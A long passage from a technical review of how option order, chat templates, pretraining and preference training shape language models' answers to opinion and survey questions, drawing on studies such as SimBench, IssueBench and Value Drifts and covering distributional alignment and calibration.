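The second and third models have the same underlying preference, but their answers differ by 11 percentage points when the options are in the usual order. Averaging reduces this difference to less than 5 points. It also pulls every preference toward 50%, more strongly when the bias is stronger. The third model's underlying preference for democracy is 60 to 40, but its average is hard to distinguish from having no opinion.

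If this description of the bias is right, you can recover the preference by multiplying the odds from the two orders and taking the square root. For the second model, the odds are 6 and 0.375, so the recovered odds are $\sqrt{6 \times 0.375} = 1.5$, or a probability of 60%. This requires exact probabilities, which open-weight models provide. It doesn't work with repeated sampling if the model gives the same letter every time, because the estimated odds are then infinite or zero.

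### Averaging over all orders in 43 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this kind of averaging to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover personal facts such as sex, health insurance and income rather than opinions, but they also have no correct answer for a model. The researchers recorded first-token distributions.

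With the options in their original order, the answers depended more on the model than on the question. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but each base model's answers were about equally spread out on both questions. Larger base models' answers had higher normalized entropy on every question, which could easily be mistaken for more diverse views.

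The researchers then averaged each model's answers over every possible order of the options, or over up to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options. For OpenAI's models, they used at most 50 orders to limit the cost. The differences between base models largely disappeared, and their normalized entropy was close to 1 whatever their size. Post-trained models varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4, the model closest to the census, was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

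These results are good evidence that letters and positions caused most of the original differences between base models. They are weaker evidence that the models had no preferences, because averaging can flatten a real preference, as in the third row of the table.

Averaging also helps explain an apparent conflict with the narrow first-token distributions that Liu and colleagues found in newer post-trained models. A model that always picks "A" has an entropy of 0 in any one order but an entropy of 1 after averaging over all orders. Studies that treat option order differently can therefore describe the same model's answers as extremely narrow or extremely varied.

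### Flat answers resemble the most divided population

A model with nearly uniform answers will seem to represent whichever population is most evenly divided. Suppose three countries split 50/50, 60/40 and 90/10 on a question. A model that answers 50/50 has total variation distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 from them. Any model that answered 50/50 would produce the same ranking, even if its training data contained nothing about the three countries.

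Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to match a group better the more evenly its answers were spread, both in the census data and in the opinion polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. This offers another explanation for some of the OpinionQA findings of Santurkar and colleagues, who reported that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. These groups had the most evenly spread answers in the income, ideology and religion categories. People aged 65 or older and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, had the least evenly spread answers in the age and marital status categories.

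Percentages that a model writes out can have the same problem without any letter bias. In a recent example, Mongolia, where answers are spread almost evenly across the options, ranked second for OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. It dropped to tenth when Liu and colleagues replaced the model's percentages with a less flat mixture of percentages and first-token probabilities. Averaged over six models, Mongolia fell 11.3 places, more than any other country, while the scores of English-speaking countries barely changed.

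They also checked whether a country's alignment score rose with the model's knowledge of everyday culture there. The correlation was higher for the mixture than for the percentages in 10 of 12 comparisons. Only 11 countries had the necessary data, so this supports the new ranking only modestly.

Researchers can check for the artifact by including a uniform distribution as an extra "model". If the uniform distribution produces nearly the same ranking of populations as the real model, the ranking is weak evidence of whose opinions the model has learned.

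### Seven kinds of change to the prompt

A prompt can vary in many ways besides option order without changing the question's meaning. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of variation on post-trained models from four open-weight families: Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. It used three datasets with answer keys (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench-Easy) and three subjective ones (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). The temperature was 0, so any change in the answer came from the prompt, not random sampling.

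For each question and kind of change, they took the number of variants that produced the most common answer, $\max_y n(y)$, and divided it by the number of valid variants $N$:

$$C = \frac{\max_y n(y)}{N} .$$

If a model chooses democracy in three of four variants, its consistency is 0.75. The table gives the averages over all four families.

| Kind of change | Keyed questions | Subjective questions | Gap |
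|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Format, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
| **Average** | **0.849** | **0.787** | **0.062** |

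Answers to subjective questions were less stable under every kind of change, though replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference. Option order and format together accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the two types of question. Models were fairly robust to changes in wording but much less so to changes in how the answers were presented.

However, the option-order figures look too low to take at face value. When a question has a correct answer, a model's most common answer must appear in at least as many of the question's variants as the correct one does. Average consistency therefore can't be lower than average accuracy, so a consistency of 0.485 means that the models got at most 48.5% of the reordered questions right. But in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found an average accuracy of about 58% or more for eight open-weight models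 with at most 8 billion parameters on a corrected version of MMLU.

Kamal and colleagues name only the model families, not the exact versions or sizes, so they may have tested weak models. Another possible explanation is that part of the analysis compared answer letters without translating them back into options, so that a model counted as inconsistent when it chose the same option under a new letter. The ranking of the other six changes doesn't depend on how the letters were compared.

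Models also differed in which changes affected them. Qwen was the most stable under reordering. Llama and Mistral were very stable on several datasets with answer keys, but much less stable on subjective questions with reordered options. The interaction between model and kind of change was highly significant, so a single robustness score would hide much of the difference between two models.

Consistency of the top answer is also a coarse measure. On a two-option question, a shift from 51% to 49% counts as a changed answer, but a shift from 95% to 55% doesn't. To compare distributions, researchers would need to measure the distance between the variants' distributions as well.

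### Order effects in newer models

Recent studies find smaller average effects, but the averages hide some large ones. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to each of 2,182 dilemmas, with each response reflecting the values of a different cultural region. *CCD-Bench* balanced the positions of the responses and found that position had a negligible effect overall. Models still mildly preferred the first option. When they chose the Confucian Asian response, it was in first place 15.6% of the time, compared with an expected 10%. These figures pool all 17 models, so opposite biases in different models could cancel out.

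*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that listing an option first made recent closed models only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. A later check found larger effects, but most came from one model, GPT-5 mini. It favored the first option by 15.8 points when restating its view freely, and the last option by 23.3 points when answering yes or no.

A small average effect can also hide changes on individual questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* measures how often a model chooses "unknown" when a question gives too little information to answer. Using one fixed order misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between "unknown" and another answer solely because of the option's position. Switches in opposite directions largely cancelled out, which is also how compressed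 models can keep their accuracy while changing many answers.

Small open-weight models can still have large biases. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved the average answers of a small Phi-3 model by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.8 steps on a five-point scale.

The order and wording of survey questions affect both people's and models' answers, but not in the same way. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models for five well-known biases. No model followed the human pattern on all five, and every model reacted significantly to changes that don't usually affect people. Models' order effects are therefore no substitute for those of human respondents.

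### Chat templates

Post-trained models usually receive a question inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Chat applications add the template automatically, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested how the template affects the variety of answers. They gave five post-trained open-weight models the same requests with and without it, at a temperature of 1. The nine tasks included answering everyday questions, finishing stories and recommending books. Replies were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When they asked for 1,024 random news items, the replies with the template were overwhelmingly science stories, while those without it also covered sports, health and politics.

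The markers were only part of the cause. Replacing them with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored some of the variety, but removing all signs of a conversation restored the most. A small Llama model trained on instructions without any template gave replies about as varied as those of a template-trained model used without its template. This suggests that models learn to give less varied answers when a prompt looks like a chat.

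A knowledge benchmark would not reveal the change, since the template-trained Llama model scored 0.487 on MMLU with the template and 0.488 without it. But on school mathematics, leaving out the template lowered its score from 0.394 to 0.239. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports the opposite on its own mathematics tests, where the template lowered accuracy in all six models. So the effect on a leaderboard average depends on the model and the test.

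In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) repeated the request for a metaphor about time with fourteen models. The models again answered mostly with rivers and weavers when the chat template was used, but without it they also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Some of the similarity between models may therefore come from the chat format. However, omitting the template can also degrade the text. In the main experiment, which used vague openings such as "Actually," and no template, about 10% of Qwen's outputs and 2% of DeepSeek's broke down into repeated phrases.

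Some format changes do not restore variety in the answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested Olmo 3 reasoning models that were stopped from writing out their reasoning before answering. The models' final answers remained about as uniform as before, on value-laden questions as well as on other tasks. The paper concludes that the narrowing is in the trained parameters. This fits the template results if training creates the narrow behavior and the chat markers help trigger it.

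None of these experiments measured how a template affects poll answers with fixed options, but it could still distort a comparison in which only one model gets its template. Format instructions also matter. When Molfese and colleagues dropped the line telling models how to format their answers, agreement between the letter probabilities and human readings of the written answers fell from 94.1 to 74.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

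### What averaging over orders can and cannot fix

Collecting more replies in a single order gives a more precise estimate of the biased distribution but doesn't remove the order bias. Telling the model that the options are in random order doesn't help much. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 91.67% of the time. The bias went away only when the researchers averaged over all 32 versions of the prompt.

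The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 2 for two options to 24 for four and 120 for five. Rotating the list so that each option appears once under each letter takes only one prompt per option. Rotation balances letters and positions but mostly keeps the same options next to each other.

Order effects are harder to correct on rating scales because shuffling the options would put "strongly agree" next to "strongly disagree". *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) therefore shuffles only options without a natural order. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) runs each rating scale in its original order and in reverse. This corrects for a preference for one end of the list, but not for the middle. On a five-point scale, option C is the midpoint in both directions, so a model that always answers "C" would appear to hold moderate views.

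Averaging over both option orders can also move a model's answers further from the public's. Suppose a model always picks "A", whatever the option says, so its answers don't reflect any knowledge of public opinion. If 95% of people choose democracy and it happens to be listed first, the model is only 0.05 from the public. Averaged over both orders, it answers 50/50 and is 0.45 away. If the public instead splits 60/40 for democracy, averaging reduces the distance from 0.40 to 0.10.

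Jang and colleagues randomly assigned each simulated person one of 36 combinations of option order, wording and persona placement. These prompt-perturbed personas reduced GPT-4o's distance from Pew's results by only 21%, about two fifths of the reduction from asking the model for the percentages directly.

The improvement was limited mainly because many answers didn't change. Among 20 questions examined more closely, the distance fell by 0.15 to 0.25 where the perturbations made each persona's answers much more varied, but didn't fall where the answers stayed nearly fixed. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had practically no effect on variety or accuracy.

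The method also adds no information about the public beyond what the model has already learned. It can move probability between options the model might choose, but it can't add an option the model never chooses under any version of the prompt. And reordering won't necessarily make answers vary in the same proportions as people's opinions.

A further test suggests that the added variety was more than random noise. For Qwen3-8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the percentages the model generated fell from 0.507 to 0.291. The pooled answers were closer to those percentages than to a uniform distribution, which was 0.360 away. Different prompts therefore seem to bring out some of the model's information about public opinion, though Jang and colleagues do not establish why reordering has this effect.

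When comparing two models, an average over option orders should be reported with the distance between the answer distributions in each order. Suppose one model splits its answers 50/50 between two options in both orders, while another always picks the option labeled "A". Their averages are identical, but the distance is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Users who always see the options in the same order would get an even mix of answers from the first model and the same answer every time from the second.

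## How pretraining and post-training shape the answers

Models still answer opinion questions differently when researchers use the same prompt and average over option orders. Much of the remaining difference comes from training, which can change both the most likely option and the probability of the others. Models A and B from the first example both favor democracy and differ only in how spread out their answers are, with A at 95/5 and B at 60/40. A model that splits 40/60 has the same spread as B but favors the economy.

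### How a small reward gap becomes a large probability gap

Preference training usually relies on a reward, a number that scores how good a reply is. A separate reward model computes it after learning from people's choices between pairs of replies. Developers then train the language model to produce high-reward replies but penalize it for moving away from the starting model. With $\pi_i$ for the trained model's probability of option $i$, $\pi_{0,i}$ for the starting model's and $r_i$ for the reward, training maximizes

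$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \beta \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{0,i}} .$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the model hasn't changed. The developer sets $\beta$, the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the best solution is to put all the probability on the highest-reward reply, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

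With two options, shifting probability toward the better one pays off until the extra penalty cancels the extra reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives that point:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \ln\frac{\pi_{0,1}}{\pi_{0,2}} + \frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta} .$$

Training multiplies each option's probability by $\exp(r_i/\beta)$ and rescales the results so they sum to one. Korbak and colleagues derive the same rule for whole texts and interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

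The table applies the rule to a base model that splits 60/40 between democracy and the economy, with a reward gap of 0.1.

| Higher reward for | $\beta$ | Odds of democracy | Democracy | Economy | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Base model) | – | 1.5 | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |
| Democracy | 0.1 | 1.5 × 2.7 | 80% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Democracy | 0.05 | 1.5 × 7.4 | 92% | 8% | 0.41 |
| The economy | 0.05 | 1.5 ÷ 7.4 | 17% | 83% | 0.65 |

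Halving $\beta$ squares the factor, so the 80/20 split becomes 92/8. Reversing the reward gap changes which answer is more likely. Raising the temperature afterward can undo the narrowing but not the reversal. At a temperature of 2, the 17/83 split becomes 31/69, so the economy is still the more likely answer.

None of this necessarily changes a model's score on questions with an answer key, because narrowing the distribution leaves the most likely answer the same and reversed opinions aren't scored. The formula describes a model that has reached the optimum, but real training runs may stop well short of it.

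### Small majorities among raters

The reward gap depends on the raters. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens when raters disagree. If a share $p$ of them prefers the reply that favors democracy, the standard reward model learns a gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{\pi_{0,1}}{\pi_{0,2}} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} .$$

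Developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and 100th power. If raters split 80/20 between two replies and the starting model gives both equal probability, a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the probability of the majority's reply to 99.9999%. The result also holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

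When raters are almost evenly split, the same exponent can decide which option leads. Suppose two companies use a $\beta$ of 0.1 and start from the same base model, which gives democracy 60% and the economy 40%. One company's raters favor democracy by 52 to 48, and the other's favor the economy by 52 to 48. After training, the first model gives democracy 77% and the second gives it 40%. A four-point difference between the rater pools becomes a 37-point difference between the models.

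This is a worst case because raters seldom compare two replies that differ only in opinion. They mostly see replies that also differ in accuracy, clarity or tone, so the reward gap between two opinions may be close to zero. If so, the formula predicts no change in either the most common answer or the spread of answers.

### Covering every answer or seeking one

*SimBench* attributes the narrowing to the different objectives of pretraining and preference training. Pretraining minimizes the KL divergence from the training text to the model, which severely penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people write. Preference training minimizes a divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to a target distribution, so a model incurs little penalty for leaving out some of the target's answers.

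For a 60/40 target with 40% on the economy, the divergence that pretraining uses grows without limit as a model's share for the economy shrinks to zero. The divergence in the other direction approaches only $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$. On this account, a base model spreads its probability across all the answers, while a post-trained model concentrates it on one.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) raises the main objection. It shows that the direction of the divergence matters less than the target distribution, which common training settings already make very narrow. Both divergences are zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a model that can reach the target should end up there whichever divergence is used. A model can represent any split between two letters, so on a two-option question the narrowing comes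 from the factor $\exp(r_i/\beta)$ in the target, and even a model that matches the target perfectly will have a narrow answer distribution.

GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio of probabilities, whatever the value of $\beta$. This suggests that reinforcement learning should not change the balance between opinions it rewards equally. Training that rewards only correct mathematics, for instance, does not reward choosing democracy over the economy.

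The explanation in *SimBench* fits long replies better. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a model can easily learn to write one acceptable text because it only has to make each successive token likely. To spread probability correctly over all acceptable texts, the model has to split probability correctly at every point where they diverge. If it can't, a small $\beta$ pushes it toward a few texts even when the target contains many.

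Neither version explains why models also give a narrower range of answers without preference training. Supervised fine-tuning has the same kind of objective as pretraining, so it should teach a model to cover every answer in its data, but the data may contain few answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much characters, places, genres and other features varied in stories written by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller base models, while larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller post-trained models.

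In separate experiments with supervised fine-tuning alone, variety fell as the models fitted the example replies more closely and as the number of examples grew. Springer and colleagues conclude that the models copy the narrow range of content in the examples along with the helpful style. This could explain why larger models lose more variety, since they fit the examples better. The evidence comes from stories rather than survey answers, but the argument applies to any set of examples that mostly takes one view of a subject.

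### Each stage of OLMo-2's training added to the narrowing

OLMo-2's developers released a version from every stage of training, so researchers can test when narrowing happens. Jang and colleagues gave each version the kind of random-draw test that GPT-4o had failed, with 200 draws from each of five stated distributions.

| OLMo-2 version | Average total variation distance from target |
|---|---|
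| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the total increase, and reinforcement learning, the last step, accounts for 15%. Its smaller share is roughly what you would expect if rewards for correct answers to checkable tasks don't favor one random draw over another.

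A second experiment varied the size of the training update. The researchers subtracted the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a factor $\alpha$, and added the result to the base model's parameters. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the fine-tuning. For OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning, the distance rose from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410. For Qwen2.5, whose update covered all of post-training, it rose from 0.198 to 0.459 and then 0.519. The prompt stayed the same, so chat formatting can't explain the increase.

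More training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code, yet its distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the post-trained assistant. Mistral-7B's distance also rose after post-training, from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developer describes only supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

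There were exceptions. The post-trained Llama-3.1-8B came much closer to the 70/30 target than its base model, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15. All the base models did badly on the two uneven five-option targets. The test measures only whether a model can vary its answers on request, not its views on any subject.

### The same recipe with different data

The versions of Olmo 3, the next generation, lost variety in their answers at different stages of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared Think, which reasons before answering, with Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The researchers also tested RL-Zero, a set of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For 15 tasks, they generated 16 replies per prompt and measured how much the replies differed in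 meaning.

| Share of the base model's variety remaining | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% | – |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples from only two other models. Instruct's examples came from a wider set of sources, and it lost more during DPO. The two models aren't fully comparable, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned version rather than the base model. Instruct therefore regained some variety that Think had lost, which suggests that broader examples can partly reverse the loss.

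RL-Zero is evidence that reinforcement learning itself is not to blame. Its figure is more striking because the reinforcement learning stage of the Think and Instruct recipe had no KL penalty, and the Think models even regained a little variety during that stage. According to the formula, training without a penalty should eventually concentrate all the probability on the best-rewarded replies. But real runs are finite, and the rewards don't push the model toward any one of several equally rewarded answers.

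These percentages measure the variety of written text, not the spread of survey answers. The two can differ because replies can express one opinion in several ways, or opposite opinions in similar words. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning, yet in a separate test its replies still tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

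### Post-training helps where people agree

*SimBench* tested how post-training affects models' predictions of human answers, using 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. It grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers and measured the change in each group's average score after post-training. Scores rose by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as people became more divided, and above an entropy of about 0.8, post-training lowered scores. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942, though averaging over groups of questions hides how much individual questions differ.

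Post-training could produce much of this pattern without changing the information a model holds about how divided people are. Suppose a base model always answers 50/50 and a post-trained model always puts all its probability on the majority's choice. If the public splits 95/5, the base model's distance from the public is 0.45 and the post-trained model's is 0.05. If the public splits 55/45, those distances are reversed. The two models do equally well at a 75/25 split, whose normalized entropy of 0.81 is almost exactly where *SimBench* found the crossover. The close match is partly luck, because real models are less extreme and many of the questions have more than two options.

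*SimBench* used a mediation analysis to estimate that post-training lowered scores by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' answer distributions (reducing entropy) and raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, for a net gain of 4.72. It attributes the gain to better instruction following. But it read the base models' answers from first-token probabilities and asked the post-trained models for percentages. The 6.46 points may therefore include the effect of switching methods, which can be large enough to reverse the ranking of a base model and its post-trained version.

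Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests and handle sensitive subjects carefully, and its effect on their answers varies by model. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared three open-weight models with copies that had this training removed. Without it, accuracy at predicting survey answers fell by 6.1 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 2.3 for Gemma 3, and barely changed for Qwen3.5. On one question about sovereignty, removing the training cut gpt-oss's accuracy from 28.2% to 18.6% but raised Gemma's from 12.0% to 18.5%.

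### One base model can acquire different opinions

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that training data can change which side a model takes. The researchers fine-tuned the same base models on two public datasets, WildChat (real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots) and Alpaca (artificial examples of everyday tasks). They then asked each version 550 questions on 11 topics (for example, whether a country should stop immigration) and had GPT-4o classify the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

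Two models fine-tuned from the same base can keep their benchmark performance yet answer the same political question differently. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, its average probability of giving a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. When they trained it on Alpaca instead, the probability of a neutral reply rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive reply rose by 0.15. They suggest that the WildChat model learned its neutrality from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Fine-tuning did not lower their models' scores on MMLU, GPQA or two other knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

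Preference training on a standard dataset usually changed the models' positions less. The preferred and rejected replies in such datasets tend to take nearly the same position, so they provide little training signal for changing the model's position. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which fits some of their results better than others. Support for climate action rose by 0.01 with DPO, but by 0.20 and 0.27 with two other methods. When the researchers built a dataset whose preferred and rejected replies took clearly different positions, preference training did change the models' positions, by an amount that depended on the method.

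### Models from different developers mostly take the same side

The largest comparison found little sign that different training gives each developer's models different politics. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 212 political issues and 1,000 writing requests from real conversations into prompts such as "write a blog about AI regulation". They tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families and classified the stance of each reply. Every model took the same stance in at least half its replies on more than 70% of the issues.

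Röttger and colleagues compared models using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Averaged over all issues, the least similar pair had a divergence of 0.02, and models from the same family were below 0.01. They call this an extremely high degree of similarity. But the scale makes the gap look smaller than it is. On a two-option question, a divergence of 0.02 is about the difference between a 60/40 and a 75/25 split. The models usually favored the same side, but some favored it noticeably more often.

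The clearest exceptions concerned China. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often wrote neutrally about China's internet restrictions and positively about its political system, while the other models were more critical. Röttger and colleagues also compared the models with voters on 20 issues, using data from an American voting-advice website. All the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the issues, and more extreme than either party's voters on 10. For example, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, but all the models consistently opposed it. The website's users are volunteers, so they may not represent each party's voters.

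A developer's country also affects a model's answers to moral questions less than you might expect. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. All the models that responded gave answers closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned less toward the American respondents than the American models did, but this difference was only about a tenth as large as the overall lean. Asking in Chinese, or telling the models to answer as Chinese citizens, changed little.

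Models could still differ in ways this method doesn't detect. Haslett and colleagues averaged each model's answers over 20 runs and adjusted them so that only the relative ratings of the items counted, which hides differences in spread. They also excluded five models from the main World Values Survey comparison because those models always refused some of the questions, such as the one on abortion.

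Studies disagree about how far models share their developers' politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites work that placed 96.3% of models in the economically left-wing, socially liberal quadrant of a political map, and other work that found neither size nor openness predicted a model's position. It also cites two studies that found Chinese models more favorable to centralized government and Western models more favorable to liberal democracy.

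The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), most models criticized the Chinese government, but DeepSeek supported it on four topics and a model from the French company Mistral did so on two. Mistral's model also reversed its position on 11 topics when the wording changed, so wording may account for some of the apparent differences between developers.

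These comparisons suggest that two models with equal leaderboard averages will favor the same side on most political issues, except where a developer's data or rules treat a subject differently. The models are more likely to differ in how consistently they favor that side. This applies mainly to ordinary post-trained assistants. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model on other data, and the *Value Drifts* experiments show how quickly its positions can then change.

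### Training on survey answers

If post-training narrows answers because its examples are narrow, training on the full range of human answers might correct this. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried it with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and OpinionQA. For each question, with $h_i$ for the share of people who chose option $i$ and $q_i$ for the model's probability, training minimized

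$$-\sum_i h_i \ln q_i .$$

The cross-entropy loss between the public's answers and the model's is smallest when the two distributions are equal. If the public splits 60/40, a model that answers 60/40 has a loss of 0.67, and one that answers 95/5 has a loss of 1.23. But in ordinary fine-tuning on a single example reply, the loss keeps falling as the model puts more probability on that reply.

The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions that the model hadn't seen in training. More than half of this gain may reflect flatter answer distributions, since applying one higher temperature to every question lowered the distance to 0.17 without retraining. But training on a single topic, such as politics, also improved the answers on almost every other topic, especially related ones.

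Despite this improvement, the fine-tuned model did worse on general knowledge. Its accuracy fell in almost all of the 15 MMLU subjects that Jo shows, and its answers became more spread out. Accuracy depends only on the top option, so training must also have changed the top option on some questions. Jo suspects that training the model to spread probability over the answer letters on opinion questions interfered with its use of the letters on factual questions.

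The loss may be avoidable. Jo also trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books. These answers are short phrases rather than letters, and training on them raised MMLU accuracy. But the model then wrote jokes without punch lines and left about a third of its stories unfinished. These results come from one very small model, so larger ones might lose less or lose different abilities.

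Larger models also predict survey answers better after such training, though the gain depends on the measure. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first on more than 400,000 survey records and 44,000 interview dialogues, then on specific survey tasks. Accuracy at predicting whether a person's attitude was positive, neutral or negative rose from 37–39% to 55–57%. The table shows how far the predicted distributions for whole groups were from the real ones.

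| Wasserstein distance for groups | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.534 | 0.302 | 0.297 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.521 | 0.447 | 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.700 | 0.372 | 0.385 |

Fine-tuning and adding a few examples to the prompt both brought the models much closer to the human distributions. Adding examples did slightly better for two of the three models, but Lin and colleagues tested only 36 group-level cases, so these small differences could easily be noise. Adding examples may be enough for someone who needs only the overall distribution. Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage for predicting individuals' answers, where adding examples reached only 40 to 45% accuracy.

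Training on other human data can also preserve the spread of answers. Centaur, the Llama model trained on psychology experiments, scored 8.54 on SimBench, higher than its base model but about half the score of the ordinary post-trained version of that base model. *SimBench* found that the ordinary version did better where people agreed, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to represent divided opinion.

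*Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to draw their answers in the proportions they state when asked for percentages. It argues that making answers more varied is not enough, because the goal is to match a particular distribution.

Developers could also change preference training itself. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards spread with a strength of $\alpha$ and one that keeps the model near its starting point with a strength of $\beta$. For two options, the optimum becomes

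$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \left(\frac{\pi_{0,1}}{\pi_{0,2}}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha} .$$

Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives the standard method. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts at 60/40 and learns from raters who split 80/20 ends up at about 81/19, close to the raters' split.

In tests with Mistral-7B, however, the best results came from values of $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1, because quality began to fall when the answers became too varied. One possible reason is that some rater disagreement is error rather than a difference of opinion. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that may have been random error. Reproducing an 80–20 split makes sense only if the 20% really hold the minority view, rather than having misread the reply.

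## Calibration with and without a correct answer

When a model gives an answer a probability of 80%, the number may reflect uncertainty about a fact or an estimate that a fifth of people would answer differently. Calibration on factual questions compares such probabilities with how often the answers are correct. When a question has no correct answer, the probabilities can instead be compared with the share of people who give each answer.

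### Two measures for keyed questions

To check whether answers given with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by probability, often ten, and compare each bin's average probability $p_m$ with its accuracy $a_m$. With $n_m$ of the $n$ answers in bin $m$, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|a_m - p_m| .$$

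The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each probability. In its simplest form, with $p_i$ for the probability of the chosen answer and $c_i$ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2 .$$

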